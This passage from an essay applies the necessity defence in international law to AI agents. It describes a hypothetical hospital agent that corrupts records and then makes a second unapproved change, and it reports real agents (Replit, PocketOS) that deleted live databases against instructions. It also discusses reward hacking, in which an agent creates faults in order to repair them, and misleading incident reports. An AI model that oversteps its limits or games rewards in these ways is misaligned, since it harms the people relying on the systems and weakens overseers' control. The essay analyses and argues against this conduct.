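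Manton replies that necessity only excuses a breach and does not make it right, so it is not strange that the state should still have to pay. He has some authority for this, since Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel all recognised a duty to compensate, and Hungary acknowledged one when it pleaded necessity over the Danube dams. The Argentine cases help him less. The *CMS* tribunal said Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded, but it misread Article 27(b) as creating the duty. The *LG&E* tribunal left the investors to bear their losses.

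At present, Article 27(b) matters only when a state can plead necessity, and a state that contributed substantially to the emergency cannot. For compensation to replace the bar, a contributing state would have to be allowed to keep the defence on condition that it paid. Lowland's farmers would then recover the value of their hay. Upland would have no duty to release the water during the emergency, and Lowland could not take countermeasures because Upland would have committed no wrongful act.

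The amount might also differ from full reparation. The term "material loss" excludes moral damage, such as an affront to a state's dignity. A tribunal would have to separate the harm done by the breach from the harm done by the crisis. Suppose a gas company was worth 100 before a crash and 40 after the government froze its tariffs, but the crash alone would have reduced its value to 70. Its material loss from the freeze is 30, not 60.

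Manton anticipates the complaint that pleading necessity is pointless if the state has to pay anyway, especially in investment cases, where the investor usually wants only money. One answer is to make the amount depend on how far the state contributed to the emergency, so that a careless state would pay for the harm its carelessness caused and a blameless one would pay less or nothing.

Article 39 offers a partial model for apportionment, since it reduces reparation where the injured side contributed to its own injury by a "wilful or negligent action or omission". For instance, if a state unlawfully detains another state's ship and the captain's negligence damages it during the detention, the detaining state may only have to return the ship as it is. The article does not cover the contribution of the state that committed the breach, but a tribunal could reason about that in a similar way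 and also take account of both sides' conduct. The International Court of Justice did not examine whether Czechoslovakia had helped to create Hungary's emergency, but it would have had a reason to under a rule of apportionment.

Dividing responsibility is difficult, as the example of the city's water reserve showed. But the aim of deterring carelessness gives a tribunal a reason to ask how much of the loss proper care would have prevented, rather than use another method. If the sale of the reserve was careless, the state should pay its neighbour for all 5 missing units in the milder drought and for 15 of the 25 in the harsher one.

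This method also works when nobody can tell whether care would have prevented a particular crisis. In the earlier calculation, precautions cut the chance of a crisis from 30 to 10 per cent, so they would have prevented two-thirds of crises. If the careless state pays two-thirds of its partners' loss whenever a crisis happens, its expected payment is 0.30 × 20 × ⅔ = 4, which equals what the precautions would have saved the partners. Since the precautions cost only 2, the state will take them. If a tribunal instead guessed at a quarter share, the expected payment would fall to 1.5, and the state would save money by being careless.

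Under apportionment, tribunals would still have to judge old policies despite problems of evidence and hindsight, but a mistake in that judgment would no longer decide the whole case.

Sykes suggests that a tribunal could let a state with little money after a crisis pay later, without charging market interest rates. Some tribunals have reduced the amount instead. Manton describes a 1999 award against an Indonesian state entity in which the arbitrators cut the claimant's lost profits partly because the full sum would tend to impoverish the country. Deferring payment seems better where it is possible. Reducing the sum because the state is poor would weaken its reason to take precautions and leave the injured side with the loss.

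In an article on economic crises and foreign investment, Ballan criticises the all-or-nothing results of investor–state arbitration and proposes mandatory insurance and shared funds as alternatives. These could ensure claimants receive something even when the state cannot pay. But insurance would weaken states' incentive to avoid creating emergencies unless careless states paid higher premiums.

Compensation would not be enough where a state created the emergency on purpose. If it were, a government could escape any treaty by engineering a crisis and paying compensation. Money also cannot make up for some losses, such as the extinction of a fish stock. The complete bar should stay for emergencies created on purpose, and it should also cover a government that knew an emergency was practically certain to follow from its conduct. Manton takes this position, and it is more attractive when combined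 with a firm duty to pay. Midland could still plead necessity even though its finance minister shelved a warning of a one-in-three chance of collapse, but it would have to compensate the investors for the harm that acting on the warning would have prevented.

The main obstacle is Article 25(2)(b) itself, under which a state either keeps the plea or loses it entirely. The better reading of the present text is therefore still that only substantial and at least negligent contributions bar the plea. Narrowing the bar further without first establishing a duty to pay could leave the injured side with nothing. If a tribunal let a careless Upland keep its plea and then followed *LG&E* in denying compensation, Lowland's farmers would bear the cost of Upland's waste heap.

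## Could an AI rely on an emergency it helped to cause?

An AI system that helped cause an emergency should not treat it as permission to override a constraint, unless the people in charge agreed to that in advance. Article 25 binds only states, so applying it to software is an analogy. AI developers have published rules on what their systems must never do, and journalists have reported on AI systems that broke their instructions. But a contribution bar for AI is an argument built on that material, not an existing rule.

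### A corrupted database

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that runs commands to maintain its prescription records. The agent needs an engineer's approval to alter the live database. At 02:00 it mistakes the live database for a test copy and changes the format of the dosage field. The change starts to corrupt 200 of the 90,000 records every minute.

The agent notices the errors at 02:10, when 2,000 records are already wrong. The engineer on call does not answer. The agent has a repair that it expects to work, and it cites the spreading damage as its reason for making this second change without approval.

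| Part of Article 25 | How it applies to the agent |
|---|---|
| Essential interest | Patients need the right doses, so the agent meets this condition easily |
| Grave and imminent peril | Met if the error count shows the damage spreading; the agent's own alarm is not enough |
| Only way | Not met if the agent may pause the database or can reach another engineer |
| No serious impairment | Not met if the repair could ruin something equally important, such as other patients' records |
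| Excluded obligations | The agent has no plea if the hospital requires approval "even during an outage" |
| Contribution | The agent's own change started the corruption |

Most real cases would fail the "only way" condition because an agent, unlike a state, usually has a superior it can ask for permission. Asking is a lawful alternative even if it is slow. The contribution bar matters only if nobody can answer in time and nothing the agent is allowed to do would stop the damage. This section assumes that both are true.

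The result then depends on the standard of fault and on how the first change came about:

| How the corruption began | Causation | Negligence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer approved the change, the agent tested it properly, and a hidden fault in the database software corrupted the records | Plea barred | Plea available | Plea available |
| The agent did not check which database it was connected to | Plea barred | Plea barred | Plea available |
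| The agent broke the old format so that a redesign the engineers had refused would become the only repair | Plea barred | Plea barred | Plea barred |

For states, the better rule bars a plea of necessity only if the state was at least negligent in contributing to the emergency, partly because it is unfair to deny a defence to a government that did nothing wrong. That reason has little force for a software agent, since making it wait for approval is hardly unfair to it.

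There is also a practical reason to be stricter. An agent that has just damaged a database has misunderstood something about it, and the same misunderstanding may affect the repair. Suppose an engineer would approve a sound repair by 02:35, when 7,000 records would be wrong. If the agent acts alone at 02:10 and succeeds, only 2,000 will be wrong, but a failed repair would ruin all 90,000. Acting alone then reduces the expected damage only if its repair is more than about 94 per cent likely to work.

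A hospital could therefore reasonably adopt the causation standard for its agent. The agent would also not have to judge whether it had been careless during an emergency. But patients may suffer from the delay even when the agent was blameless.

### Rewards for solving problems

An AI agent can influence the situation it later reports. It may change a system, read the resulting error messages, and write the summary an engineer relies on. It may also have a reason to cause trouble.

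*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early example of this problem. An office robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work" to earn more reward. The paper treats this as reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its reward but defeats the designer's purpose. The robot is hypothetical, so the example explains how the incentive could arise but not how often it does.

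The incentive to cause faults and then repair them is difficult to remove. Suppose an operator trains an agent by giving it 10 points for each fault it repairs and deducting 20 for each fault that the operator traces to the agent. If the operator traces four in ten of the faults the agent causes, a fault that the agent causes and then repairs earns it 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2 points on average. The deduction would have to exceed 25 points for causing faults to lower the agent's score. If misleading incident reports from the agent cut the share of faults traced to two in ten, the deduction would have to exceed 50.

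The operator could instead reward the agent for having few errors in the database at the end of each week. The agent would then earn nothing by breaking a record and repairing it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and an agent could similarly stop looking for errors.

An emergency exception can make these incentives worse, because a fault then also lets the agent take actions that are otherwise forbidden. A contribution bar removes that extra gain, but the agent still earns points for the repair, so the bar cannot make up for a badly designed reward.

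Training gives another reason against limiting the contribution bar to emergencies the system intended. It strengthens whatever conduct earned a reward, whether or not the system had anything like a plan. An agent rewarded for repairing faults might learn careless habits that keep producing faults to repair, without aiming at any particular fault.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized*, quoted the agent calling this a "catastrophic failure on my part". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the user, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, and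 the agent confirmed that it had. Earlier in the project, Lemkin had complained that an apology email by the agent contained lies or half-truths.

A similar incident in April 2026 affected PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, an agent running an Anthropic model in the coding tool Cursor was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before release. It encountered a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it itself, using an access token that was meant for a limited function but gave broad powers over the company's cloud systems.

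In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote that the agent deleted the company's live database and its volume-level backups with a single command, in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

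Neither incident fully matches the hospital example. The Replit agent reportedly broke a freeze and destroyed data, but the reports don't describe it using that damage to justify another forbidden change. At PocketOS the agent exceeded its instructions to solve a problem that nobody accuses it of causing, and its solution created the emergency. These cases are good evidence that agents sometimes override limits and do serious harm, but not that an agent has created a problem in order to solve it.

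The PocketOS agent could not rely on Article 25 even without the contribution bar, because a credentials problem in a staging environment is not a grave peril and the agent could have asked for help. The bar would matter if the agent had then attempted an unapproved rescue of the data. It could truthfully have said that the backups were gone, but only because it had deleted them. This is a strong reason to apply the bar to an agent that removes its own alternatives as well as to one that creates the danger.

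The agent was not the only contributor to the emergency at PocketOS, since people had made the token too powerful and left it where the agent could reach it. Crane blamed systemic failures at two vendors. An inquiry that considered only the agent's conduct would have the same weakness as the judgment against Hungary, in which the Court did not examine Czechoslovakia's role.

### Rules with no emergency exception

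Developers can avoid the question of contribution by making some limits absolute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for their models both contain such limits.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, mostly asks the model to weigh considerations and use judgement. But it also contains "hard constraints" on things Claude should never do. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's article introducing the document, says the company reserves these for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Fixed rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but Anthropic accepts that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

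In its equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits itself to "red-line principles", including that its models should never facilitate "critical and high severity harms". OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 but left the red lines unchanged, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

The closest legal comparison is with peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, which necessity can never excuse breaking. If a limit is absolute, even a good argument does not permit crossing it. This is useful when the agent making the argument may also have created the emergency it relies on, because nobody has to establish who caused the emergency, and the agent cannot gain permission by causing one. The drawback is that the agent must also hold back in a real emergency it had no part in, so absolute limits make most sense where wrongly crossing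 them would be far worse than wrongly refusing to.

The hospital's rule about its database is unlikely to be in that class. It is an ordinary instruction from the organisation using the agent, which could write an emergency exception if it wanted one. Several parts of the revised Model Spec still bear on the example, as Mowshowitz describes them:

- **Side effects.** A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. An agent that followed this would have been more careful with what it took to be a test copy.
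- **Indirect action.** A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating. The hospital's agent could not ask another agent to run the repair.
- **Predicted consent.** A model should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made.

The last of these addresses the agent's most persuasive argument, that the engineer would surely have approved the repair if awake. That may well be true, but the engineer did not approve it, and the prediction comes from the agent that made the original mistake.

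OpenAI also asks its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That resembles a negligence standard for the first change, but it does not settle whether an agent that made that change carelessly can still rely on an emergency exception later.

These rules describe how models should behave, but models do not always follow them. The German trade press article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The current online text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude.

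### How an agent differs from a state

An agent may hold even more of the evidence about its own role than a state does. The engineer who needs that evidence has minutes to decide, while a tribunal can take years. Putting the burden of proof on the agent will not help much if its report is wrong or incomplete, so the hospital needs a record the agent cannot edit, such as a log the database server keeps separately.

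The deterrence argument also changes, because an agent has no money to lose. A rule affects its conduct only if its training or software implements it. Liability can still influence the hospital and the developer, which decide how much access the agent has and how many engineers are on call. Applying the contribution bar to the agent should therefore not excuse a hospital that left only one person to answer the phone.

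The bar is also harsher for a well-behaved agent than for a state. A state that cannot plead necessity may still break its treaty, protect its people and pay compensation afterwards. An agent that reliably obeys its rules will not make the forbidden change, so the patients suffer all the harm its inaction causes. Where lives may depend on a quick response, the hospital should approve some limited measures in advance. For example, it might let the agent pause all changes to the database for 30 minutes, whoever caused the fault. The agent would then be acting within its instructions and would need no emergency exception.

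### What the agent must still do

An agent that loses permission to override the rule still has its other duties. Like a state that cannot plead necessity, it should stop its own harmful activity. It should also report what happened and help by any permitted means.

The agent should include its own part in the report, even if it is unsure what caused the damage. In the hospital example, a useful message would list the 02:00 change, the error counts before and after it, and any surviving backups. The agent can also keep calling engineers, preserve the logs and test the repair on a separate copy.

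This preparation can prevent much of the harm that waiting would cause. If an engineer answers at 02:30 and finds a clear report and a tested repair, approving it may take only five minutes, by which time 7,000 records will be damaged. Without them, the engineer might spend an hour finding the cause and five minutes on the repair, so the corruption would continue until 03:35 and damage 19,000 records.

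Stopping safely sometimes requires further action. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that could cause harm if it suddenly stopped acting while carrying a heavy box. An agent that halts halfway through moving records between two databases might leave both unusable. The hospital should decide beforehand what a safe stop involves and permit the agent to carry it out, including any small change to the live database that this requires.
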